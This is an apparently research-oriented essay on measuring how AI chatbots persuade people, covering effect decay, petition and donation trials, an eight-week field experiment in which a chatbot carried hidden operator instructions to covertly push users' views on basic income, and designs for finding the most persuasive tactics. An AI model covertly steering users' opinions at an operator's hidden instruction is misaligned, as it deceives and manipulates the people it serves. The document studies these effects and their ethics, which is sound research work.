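Most effects so far are changes in opinion, measured minutes after a conversation that people were paid to have. A campaign or a regulator usually wants to know whether people act on the new opinion, how long they keep it, and whether they would have had the conversation outside a study. Effects on these outcomes tend to be smaller, so trials need many more people to detect them.

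### What non-exposure and fading cost

Suppose only a share c of the people assigned to a persuasive chatbot hear its argument. If the assignment doesn't affect the others, the average effect of assignment, called the intent-to-treat effect, is c times the effect on those who hear the argument. Detecting it takes 1/c² times as many people as a trial in which everyone assigned to the chatbot hears the argument. If the argument shifts the opinions of those who hear it by 10 points, a trial needs 98 people per arm when everyone assigned to the chatbot hears it, but about 39,000 per arm when one in 20 does.

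A trial also needs more people if the effect fades before it is measured. If 40% of an effect survives a month, detecting what is left takes 1/0.4², or about six times as many people as detecting the initial effect. If, in addition, only half the group heard the argument, the average effect after a month is a fifth of the original and the trial needs 25 times as many people.

Differences between tactics also shrink over time. If one tactic leads another by 2.3 points straight after the conversation, a trial needs 1,855 people per arm to detect the difference. If only 40% of that lead remains at follow-up, the trial needs about 11,600 per arm.

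Actions are also noisier than opinions. Someone either signs a petition or doesn't, so if about half of people sign, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. In the British conversation experiments, adjusting for earlier answers cut the standard deviation of opinions to about 16 points. That adjustment helps less with a petition, because nobody could have signed it before. With these standard deviations, detecting a 2.3-point difference in opinion takes 760 people per arm, and detecting a difference of 2.3 percentage points in signing takes 7,400.

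### How quickly effects fade

In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained for conversations about the 10 main issues, and 42% for those about the 697 other issues.

Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert persuaders, waited longer. In September 2026, they asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The human persuaders' remaining effect is no longer statistically significant, but it could still be about a quarter of the original.

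The AI's lead over the humans was 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). This estimate is more precise than the one for the AI's own effect, probably because the control group was small. In the first two of the four studies, 1,547 conversations served as controls, compared with 6,489 with the unrestricted AI and about 4,200 with humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. This is a good argument about the 14% of the AI's effect that lasted, but it doesn't show whether the other 86% was a real change of mind that faded or was never a real change.

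Velez and colleagues tracked an effect almost week by week in a pilot for their field experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The persuasive instructions shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced ones. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and in the next five surveys it was 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.03, each with a standard error of about 0.04.

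Only two of these six later estimates, 0.10 and 0.08, were statistically significant, but a slow decline with some noise is much more likely than an effect that disappeared and came back for a week.

| Persuasion | Time since first measurement | Share of effect left | Increase in sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction about social media | 3 weeks | 58% | 3 times |
| British conversations with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% | 6 to 8 times |
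| Hidden instruction about social media | 8 weeks | 35% | 8 times |
| AI in the trial of expert persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 14% | about 50 times |

The shares are rough, especially in the last two rows, where the remaining effect is not much larger than its margin of error.

### Expert persuaders and donations

The trial of expert persuaders had about 1,000 conversations for each group of humans. The AI beat ordinary Prolific workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and debaters who had reached the semifinals of a major international competition by 4.6. Each interval extends about 1.5 points to either side, so the AI clearly beat every group, but the order of the human groups is less certain.

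Only 19 canvassers took part in that comparison, but this is probably not a serious weakness, because canvassers are likely to vary less than written messages do. Within the groups in the first two studies, individual persuaders' true effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If canvassers vary by a similar amount, using 19 of them adds less than 0.2 points to the standard error.

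In the fourth study, people talked by text to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked to the AI, 1,019 to a canvasser and 341 to an AI about something unrelated.

| Comparison | Extra donation per person | 95% interval |
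|---|---|---|
| AI against canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |
| AI against control | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers against control | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is more than eight standard errors from zero. The claim that the AI was about three times as effective is much less certain. It depends on the canvassers' own effect, and the control group was too small to estimate that precisely. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a ratio between 2 and 12.

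The gap was large enough that a trial with about 135 people per arm would have had 80% power to detect it, given that donations had a standard deviation of about 43p after adjustment. Detecting a 2p difference between two fundraising tactics would take more than 7,000 people per arm.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, so at most about a third of the original gap remained. But if 14% of it had remained, as with the AI's effect on opinions, the follow-up would have had only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference.

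Talking to an AI doesn't always change how much people donate. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) compared people who discussed a donation with an AI adviser, people who discussed it with another person, and people who received no advice. Participants found the AI more convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that an AI can change donations, since advising someone about a donation is different from trying to get one. Cheung's result is another reason not to treat ratings of how convincing an AI seems as evidence that it changes behaviour.

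### Petitions and the ranking of tactics

The tactic that changes opinions most may not be the best at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, who gave 17,950 responses. An AI tried to get each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address.

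The conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants could also give part of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and the AI increased those donations by an average of 8p. It also increased the number of times people clicked a button to raise money by 2.3 out of a possible 100, but that result was no longer significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

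The second experiment compared eight tactics, with about 1,000 people each and 2,000 in the control group. An AI that could combine all the tactics did best, raising petition signing by 23.7 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how to act came next, at 21.2 points. Supplying facts about the issue came last, at 16.2 points, though it was among the best tactics for increasing people's support for the petition.

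The tactics were not all equally effective (p = 0.002), but they probably differ by less than the observed range of 7.5 percentage points. If about half of participants signed, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 4.5 percentage points between the best and worst of eight equally effective tactics. The standard error of the difference between two tactics would be about 2.2 percentage points, so the experiment can't show that combining tactics is more effective than planning.

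The evidence against the fact-based tactic is moderately strong. In the second experiment, it trailed the average of the other seven tactics by about 4 percentage points, or 2.4 standard errors by the same calculation. In the first, an AI supplying facts about the issue increased petition signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for an AI following other persuasive prompts, even though the AI supplying facts increased support for the petition almost three times as much. At the very least, the information prompt's lead in opinion trials doesn't seem to carry over to signing petitions.

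The researchers also tested whether conditions that changed opinions more led more people to sign. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight tactics in the second. They describe the two effects as uncorrelated, which is too strong a claim for so few data points. The confidence intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.6 and from −0.6 to 0.8. Noise in each condition's estimate would also pull the correlation towards zero, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible.

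One reason opinion change and signing are only weakly related could be that they occur in different people. In an exploratory analysis, the AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, but mostly increased signing among people who did. A trial that measures only opinions could miss almost all of the effect on existing supporters.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

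Participants in the petition and donation studies were still paid to have the persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and its operator has secretly told it to influence them. They built a platform similar to ChatGPT and emailed invitations to almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled.

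After about four weeks, during which people got used to the platform, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks in August and September 2026:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
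- 632 people also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The chatbot's hidden instruction was to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. If a closing paragraph on the subject seemed forced, the platform deleted it before the user saw it.

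The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They did this for all three groups, which kept the comparison fair. By the end, the share in the first group had risen to 60%. Reaching that share without the additions would have taken about 11 more weeks, so 60% overstates the exposure to expect in ordinary use.

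Mentions did not always include an argument, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued for its assigned side.

The final survey had 2,566 respondents, and the response rate was almost the same in each group. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (standard error 0.018, interval from just below zero to 0.069). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations (interval from 0.31 to 0.41).

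### How precise the estimate was

The main comparison was between 1,154 people who had used the covertly persuasive chatbot and 1,412 who had not. Without any adjustment, its standard error in standard deviations would have been:

√(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) ≈ 0.040

The researchers asked for people's views on basic income six times before the treatment began and included all six answers in their statistical model. The actual standard error was 0.018, or 45% of what would be expected without this adjustment. Since 0.45² is about 0.2, the earlier answers must have removed about four fifths of the variance. Without them, the researchers would have needed about five times as many people to get the same precision.

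Even so, the minimum detectable effect was 2.8 × 0.018, or about 0.05. If the true effect was 0.034, the experiment had about 47% power with an ordinary two-sided test and 60% with a one-sided test. The final survey would have needed about 5,600 people to reach 80% power with a two-sided test, or about 27,000 without the earlier measurements.

The low exposure explains much of this shortfall. Among people who took the final survey, being assigned to the covert chatbot raised the share who heard it argue its side by 51 percentage points. If nearly everyone had heard it, as the researchers expected, the effect would have been about twice as large and power would have been above 90%.

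Velez and colleagues call the effect statistically significant because they used a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which tests only whether opinions moved in the chatbot's direction. A two-sided test would have given almost exactly 0.05, which is why the 95% interval touches zero. The researchers had registered the one-sided test before they collected any outcomes, so the results didn't influence that choice. However, a one-sided test can't provide evidence of a backlash, which is a real possibility if users notice that a chatbot is pushing a view.

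The evidence that covert persuasion worked at all is therefore fairly weak. There is much stronger evidence that any effect was small, because even the top of the interval, 0.069, is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. That conclusion holds whether the true effect is 0.034 or zero.

The surveys during the treatment period add little evidence. None of the seven weekly estimates was significant, but their standard errors were 0.017 to 0.020, and for most of that time few people had heard any argument. The researchers cancelled a further survey, planned for four weeks after the last one, because the effect was so small. If 40% of the effect had survived, a survey with the same precision would have had about an 11% chance of detecting it.

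### Why the effect was so small

Non-exposure explains only part of the gap. Dividing the 0.034 by the 51-percentage-point difference in exposure gives an estimated effect of 0.068 on those who heard an argument because of their assignment. The interval runs from 0 to 0.136, all of it well below the 0.36 from an open conversation. This estimate assumes that neutral mentions of basic income had no effect.

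The covert arguments were also short. In conversations where the chatbot brought up basic income, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Long, informative conversations worked best in the survey experiments.

Timing probably mattered as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while people might have read the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. If the open conversation's effect had faded to 40% of its original size, as effects did after a month in Britain, it would have been 0.14, about twice the 0.068. Many of the covert arguments were less than a month old, so fading would explain somewhat less of the gap than this.

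Velez and colleagues found some direct evidence that the effect fades. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099, with a standard error of 0.035. That implies an effect of about 0.01 for everyone else. The difference is only about two standard errors, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results.

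Velez and colleagues also looked at whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They used conversations from before the treatment to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger in the first group. They take this as a sign that the message itself had little effect.

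That test would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect proportional to the number of persuasive conversations. Such an effect would make the two groups differ by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.044.

### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because they measure what happens once a persuasive conversation has started without accounting for how rarely one starts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning. On those figures AI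 is cheaper, but by much less than the cost of generating text would suggest.

The exposure problem would be worse on many other issues. On the researchers' platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, so at most about 2.6% of them would have raised abortion in eight weeks. Even if those conversations were as persuasive as the open one about basic income, the average effect would be less than 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 180,000 people per arm to detect it.

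A company could also raise the subject more often than the researchers did, argue at greater length or train the model specifically to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training can make a model considerably more persuasive. Velez and colleagues tested one restrained instruction without this training, so their result is a poor guide to the most a company could achieve.

They reply that users would notice a more forceful chatbot and leave. Even with the restrained chatbot in their experiment, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the platform felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. These differences were each 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and only just significant after correction for multiple tests. Trust in the platform and the number of messages people sent did not fall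 detectably. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a company would lose many users.

The experiment tested a single issue, basic income, which the researchers chose because few people have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about work and money. They expect smaller effects on more polarising subjects, which is plausible, but an experiment on one issue can't show how much the effect varies between issues.

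Other writers doubt that the persuasion seen in studies has carried over to ordinary use. Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in trials, people would have seen it working by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This is reasonable evidence against very large effects but weak evidence against small ones, because a shift of one percentage point is hard to notice in ordinary polls and harder still to attribute to AI.

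Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world, but stresses how hard it is to know. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, capturing attention and changing which ideas people find appealing, and neither a ten-minute conversation nor two sentences about basic income tests much of that.

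Velez and colleagues estimate a gain of 1 percentage point in support for basic income, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. They acknowledge that an effect this small could still matter in a close election. Among 10 million users, the estimate equals a gain of 100,000 votes, but the interval runs from a loss of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000. To detect a true gain of 1 percentage point with 80% power, the final survey would have needed about 37,000 people instead of 2,566.

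## Designs that learn more from the same number of participants

Few teams can recruit the 37,000 people that a field trial would need to detect a gain of one percentage point, so they need to use participants efficiently. Suppose 20 tactics all worked on simulated users, and a team wants to know which works best on people. If the standard deviation is 25 points and earlier opinions explain half the variation, the team needs 4,900 people per tactic to have 80% power to detect a 1-point difference between any two tactics. That adds up to 98,000 people before any correction for multiple tests, while a two-stage plan needs about 17,000.

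| Stage | Participants | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 for each of the 20 tactics | Which tactic looks best |
| 2 | 3,300 new people for the winner, 3,300 for a plain instruction to be persuasive, 500 for no persuasion | How much better the winner is |

This design needs fewer participants because it doesn't try to rank every tactic. Stage 1 has no control group because the team only compares tactics with each other. In this stage, the team should use several wordings of each tactic's instructions, since one wording may be unusually good or bad.

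### Why the winner looks better than it is

In stage 1, the standard error of each tactic's average is √(0.5 × 25²/500), or about 0.79 points. If the tactics' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimates will have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.79²), or about 1.27 points. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 2.4 points better than the average tactic, but its true advantage will be about 1.5 points.

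The other 0.9 points are luck. A tactic comes first partly because it is good and partly because the 500 people who received it happened to be easy to persuade. More than half the time, another tactic is actually better. Even if all 20 tactics were equally persuasive, the winner would look 1.5 points better than average. Unlike the exaggeration in small pilots, this exaggeration comes just from choosing the highest result, without any significance test.

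Researchers can correct for this by shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards the average of all the tactics:

shrunken estimate = average + factor × (estimate − average)

factor = τ² / (τ² + standard error²) = 1 / (1 + 0.625) ≈ 0.62

Here τ is the standard deviation of the tactics' true effects. Multiplying 2.4 by the shrinkage factor, 0.62, gives the 1.5 points. The factor is smaller when the estimates are noisier. With equal groups, shrinkage changes the effect the team expects from the winning tactic but keeps the tactics in the same order.

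The team doesn't know τ and has to estimate it by subtracting the chance variation from the variation among its 20 results. Twenty results give only a rough estimate, and in 95% of such trials the estimated factor would fall between about 0.2 and 0.8. Shrinkage also assumes that the true effects roughly follow a bell curve. If 19 tactics are equally good and one is far better, the formula will shrink the best tactic's estimate too much.

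### Confirming the winner on new people

A fresh sample avoids both problems, because luck in the first sample can't carry over to people who weren't in it. Cross-fitting, which produced the held-out estimate for the strongest British combination, also uses different data to choose a combination and to measure its effect. But recruiting new people, perhaps from another survey platform, has the added benefit of protecting against faults that affected the whole first sample.

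Suppose the plain instruction is as persuasive as the average tactic. If the team plans stage 2 around the 2.4-point advantage it saw, the formula gives about 850 people per group, which gives only 42% power to detect a true advantage of 1.5 points. Planning for 1.5 points gives 2,180 per group. That is still too few, because 1.5 is an average and the winner's true advantage could easily be 0.6 points higher or lower. Allowing for that, about 3,300 people per group give an 80% chance of a significant result. The 500 people who hear no argument are enough to measure the winner's full effect to within about 1.7 points either way.

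If the team had instead put everyone in stage 1, with 855 people per tactic, the chosen tactic's expected advantage would have been 1.6 points rather than 1.5. Losing about a tenth of a point seems worthwhile for the unbiased estimate that stage 2 provides.

### Factorial assignment

In a factorial trial, the computer assigns several features of the persuasion independently, and each participant counts towards every comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues used this design to test two kinds of persuasion training. Their Llama models had neither, one or both, so every conversation helped to measure the effect of each kind.

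The team with 20 tactics could break them into, say, five components, such as facts, stories, questions, moral appeals and rebuttals. Switching each component on or off at random gives 32 combinations, with each component on for about 5,000 people and off for about 5,000. The minimum detectable effect of a component is then 1.0 point, versus 3.1 points when comparing two separate tactics with 500 people each.

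The drawback is that each component's estimated effect is an average over all the settings of the other components. Some of those combinations may be odd, such as an AI that has to tell stories, cite studies and ask open questions within seven turns. If facts work well only without stories, the average won't show it, and the trial can't reliably detect an interaction between two components smaller than about 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant interaction between their training methods (p = 0.558), but that doesn't show that the two effects simply add up.

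Some researchers design trials to measure interactions instead. *Adaptive Randomization in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Gosciak, Molitor and Lundberg, 2026) presents a design that adjusts assignment during the trial to learn how widely the effect of one attribute varies with the other attributes. In its example, people judge which of two immigrants deserves admission, and the weight they put on education may depend on the immigrant's age or country of origin. The same design might suit trials of a persuasion tactic whose effect depends on the AI model.

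### Adaptive assignment

An adaptive trial assigns more participants to promising treatments while it is running. *Adaptive Experimental Design* (Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green, 2021) explains the most common method, Thompson sampling.

1. The first batch of participants is spread evenly over the treatments.
2. The researchers calculate each treatment's probability of being the best, given the results so far.
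3. They assign the next batch in proportion to those probabilities, then repeat the calculation.

Offer-Westort and colleagues simulated trials with nine treatments and ten batches of 100 people, 10,000 times per design.

| True success rates | Best treatment found, adaptive | Best treatment found, fixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| One at 20%, eight at 10% | 97% | 91% |
| One at 20%, one at 18%, seven at 10% | 72% | 64% |
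| One at 11%, eight at 10% | 19% | 18% |

Adaptive assignment helped when some treatments were clearly worse than others. In the last row it barely helped, and it raised the typical error in estimating the best treatment's success rate from 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

Real trials showed the same contrast. When Offer-Westort and colleagues tested wordings of ballot measures on 1,000 people, one right-to-work proposal took an early lead and was eventually shown to 721 of them. The minimum-wage proposals were all popular, and the leading one finished with only a 22% probability of being the best. In another trial, they kept the control group about as large as the leading treatment's group. A lottery prize raised the accuracy of Republicans' answers to factual questions by 4.1 percentage points, with a standard error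 of 1.7. Groups of equal size would have had an expected standard error of 2.5 and needed about twice as many people to reach the same precision.

Persuasion tactics probably resemble the minimum-wage proposals more than the right-to-work ones. If the team drops the ten weakest tactics halfway through stage 1 and spreads the remaining 5,000 people over the other ten, the chosen tactic will be at most 0.1 points better on average, even if the team never drops a good tactic by mistake. Offer-Westort and colleagues also found that most of the gain in precision came from using two batches instead of one, which the two-stage plan already does.

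Adaptive trials can also mislead when opinions drift during the trial, because a tactic that receives most of its people late can look better or worse than it is. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* suggests assigning some people by fixed probabilities in every period, then giving more weight to people whose assignment was unlikely. Another approach adapts to the spread of outcomes instead of their average. *Batch Adaptive Designs to Improve Efficiency in Social Science Experiments* (Blackwell, Pashley and Valentino, 2023) uses a pilot batch to find which groups vary most, then makes those groups larger. This helps when the spreads differ a lot. If one tactic leaves opinions with a standard deviation of 25 and the other with 20, the best split needs only about 1% fewer participants than an equal split.

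### Stopping early

A team that keeps checking its results and stops at the first significant one will find too many effects that don't exist. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the false-positive rate is 14%. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, notes that editors at the website Upworthy stopped headline tests based on the results so far, so ordinary p-values from the archive of those tests may be wrong.

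Sequential testing lets a team check the results before a trial ends, using stricter thresholds set in advance. If the team checks stage 2 once, when half the participants have finished, the O'Brien–Fleming rule lets it stop there if the difference is at least 2.80 standard errors from zero. Otherwise the trial continues, and the threshold at the end is 1.98. If the true advantage is 1.5 points, the trial has a 36% chance of stopping halfway, which reduces the number of participants by 18% on average. The final threshold is barely stricter than the usual 1.96, so the team loses very little power.

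Stopping early makes estimates somewhat less accurate, because the trials that stop early are those with high estimates. Here, those estimates would average 2.1 points.

The team can also plan to stop the trial for futility if the winner is behind the plain instruction at the halfway point. This rule will stop half of all trials in which the winner has no real advantage, and fewer than 1% of those in which its advantage is 1.5 points.

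### Simulated respondents

Language models can also simulate participants. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), by Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested this on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 Americans. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But GPT-4 predicted effects that were too large, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by the economist Bickley.

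A high correlation across 70 experiments doesn't mean that a model can choose among 20 similar tactics. Some experiments have large effects and others almost none, and those are easier to tell apart than similar tactics. The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, in which many treatments compete on one outcome. Simulation is also poor at predicting interactions. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

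More recent tests are mixed. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with simulated people who decided in groups. The simulated effects pointed in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons, which is encouraging, but guessing would do at least as well 11% of the time. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulation to decide which treatments are worth testing on people, a use modest enough for evidence of this strength.

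Making the simulated people more detailed doesn't reliably help. Maiorano asked two models to pick the most-clicked headline in 190 Upworthy tests that had a clear winner. The models picked correctly 39% and 42% of the time when they played ten readers with different demographics, and 55% and 62% of the time when they played a generic reader. A less controlled comparison on Reddit posts favoured the ten readers.

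In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. The average correlation between predicted and real answers was only 0.20, and the predictions varied too little from person to person.

The models' errors may also favour particular tactics. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people in online debates where the original posters had said which replies changed their views. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A team that screens tactics on simulated users may therefore discard effective emotional stories, and a human trial can't reveal that mistake if it tests only the 20 that passed the screening.

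### Why more simulated people add so little

Each simulated respondent is another draw from the same model, so simulating more of them gives a more precise estimate of what the model predicts but doesn't bring that prediction closer to what people do. If a team adds 10,000 simulated people to its 10,000 real ones and calculates standard errors as if all 20,000 were real, its confidence intervals will be about 29% too narrow.

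Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose average answer would be equally accurate:

worth = variance of one person's answer / average squared error of the model

On 961 older survey questions, predictions from 16 models were each as informative as answers from 6 to 23 people, depending on the model. Combining all 16 was only as informative as answers from 25 people, because the models mostly made the same errors. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

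Bang and colleagues applied their measure to survey answers, but it also works for the treatment effects of the 20 tactics. Assuming that every tactic is average gives a typical error of 1 point. Once adjusting for participants' earlier opinions has removed half the variance, that assumption provides as much information as 312 participants per tactic. Shrinkage already uses this information, so a simulator helps only if it predicts better than the assumption does. If its predictions correlate at 0.5 with the tactics' true effects, it adds the equivalent of about 100 participants per tactic, or 2,100 in total. At a correlation of 0.2, it adds about 260 in total. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because all 20 tactics have already done well in simulation, so the simulator may add little information about which is best.

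Researchers can use a model's predictions to reduce noise without assuming they are accurate. In prediction-powered inference, they simulate many people, measure how far the model is off on the real participants, and subtract that error. A bad model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when such methods improve precision and provides software for dividing a budget between people and predictions. Zhu and colleagues found that adding predictions sometimes improved estimates from a human sample that overrepresented certain groups.

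The gain depends on how well the model predicts individual answers. The correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found would reduce the variance by at most 4%, whereas asking people for their opinion beforehand halves it in the worked plan. More accurate models could increase the gain. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on the responses of about 400,000 people in 210 experiments, which improved predictions for unseen studies (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*).

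Planning sample size is the worst use of simulated data. If the simulated effect is twice the real one, the planned sample will be a quarter of what the trial needs. If the simulated opinions also have a standard deviation of 20 when the real one is 25, the planned sample will be about a sixth of what the trial needs.

### Answers that an AI wrote

Some paid participants may let a chatbot fill in the survey, and fraudsters may automate whole accounts. Such answers are hard to spot because they look sensible.

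If 10% of the answers come from AI that doesn't respond to the persuasion, the measured effect shrinks by 10% and the trial needs 23% more people. The problem is worse if the AI responds differently from a person. Suppose 5% of participants are automated, and these move 30 points after a conversation full of facts but only 10 after a story. That adds 1 point to the fact-based tactic's lead, as much as the typical difference between tactics. The bias could well run in this direction, given how models weighed emotion and credibility in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* Recruiting more people from the same source doesn't remove this bias.

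The writing test in the British conversation experiments screens out careless participants, but a chatbot can pass it. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research that found better data on Prolific than on other platforms. Researchers can add checks on typing and pasting, or verify identities. They should base exclusions on what people did before assignment, because a dull tactic might lead more people to have a chatbot reply for them, and removing those people would unbalance the groups. If researchers discover chatbot use only after assignment, they can report the results with and without those participants.

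### How many people to expose

Every extra participant is another person the researchers try to manipulate, which is a reason to keep trials small. But if a trial is too small, the researchers expose people to manipulation and learn little from it. With 1,000 people in stage 1, or 50 per tactic, the winning tactic would appear 5.0 points better than average, but its true advantage would be only 0.7 points. With 10,000 people, its true advantage would be 1.5 points, and with 100,000 it would be 1.8. Increasing the number of participants from 1,000 to 10,000 is therefore much easier to justify than increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000.

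In a trial of manipulation, adaptive methods that move participants to the best-performing option send more people to the most manipulative tactic. The slides *Adaptive field experiments* defend some adaptive methods on ethical grounds because they move participants in this way, but that reasoning suits trials of medicines, not manipulation. Simulated screening exposes nobody to the tactics, which is a good reason to use it first despite its faults.

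Consent is difficult because fully explaining the study beforehand changes the result. In the British disclosure trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, telling people the chatbot's aim and showing them its instructions removed more than half of the chatbot's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the full explanation only after the conversation, and ethics or research boards at Oxford, MIT and the AI Security Institute reviewed their research. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants who hadn't been talking to humans learned this only at the end.

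A debriefing doesn't necessarily undo the persuasion. The British participants all received one, yet around two fifths of the effect remained a month later. The AI models had also made 466,769 checkable claims to them, 19% of which the fact-checking model rated as inaccurate. A better debriefing would correct the false claims in each person's own conversation, and an automated fact-checker could now help with this.

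Researchers can also pick issues where persuasion does little harm. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to stay truthful while it argued against economic misconceptions, so the people it persuaded moved closer to what most academic economists think. For many of their issues, Hackenburg and colleagues generated equal numbers of liberal and conservative positions, which stops a trial from pushing thousands of people in one political direction. But a tactic that works for a true or harmless claim may not work as well for a harmful one.

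To protect participants, the team should also decide in advance when to stop testing a tactic. With 500 people per tactic, it could suspend any tactic after two reports of serious distress. If everyone affected reports it, this rule would suspend 96% of tactics that seriously distress one person in 100, and fewer than 3% of those that seriously distress one in 2,000.
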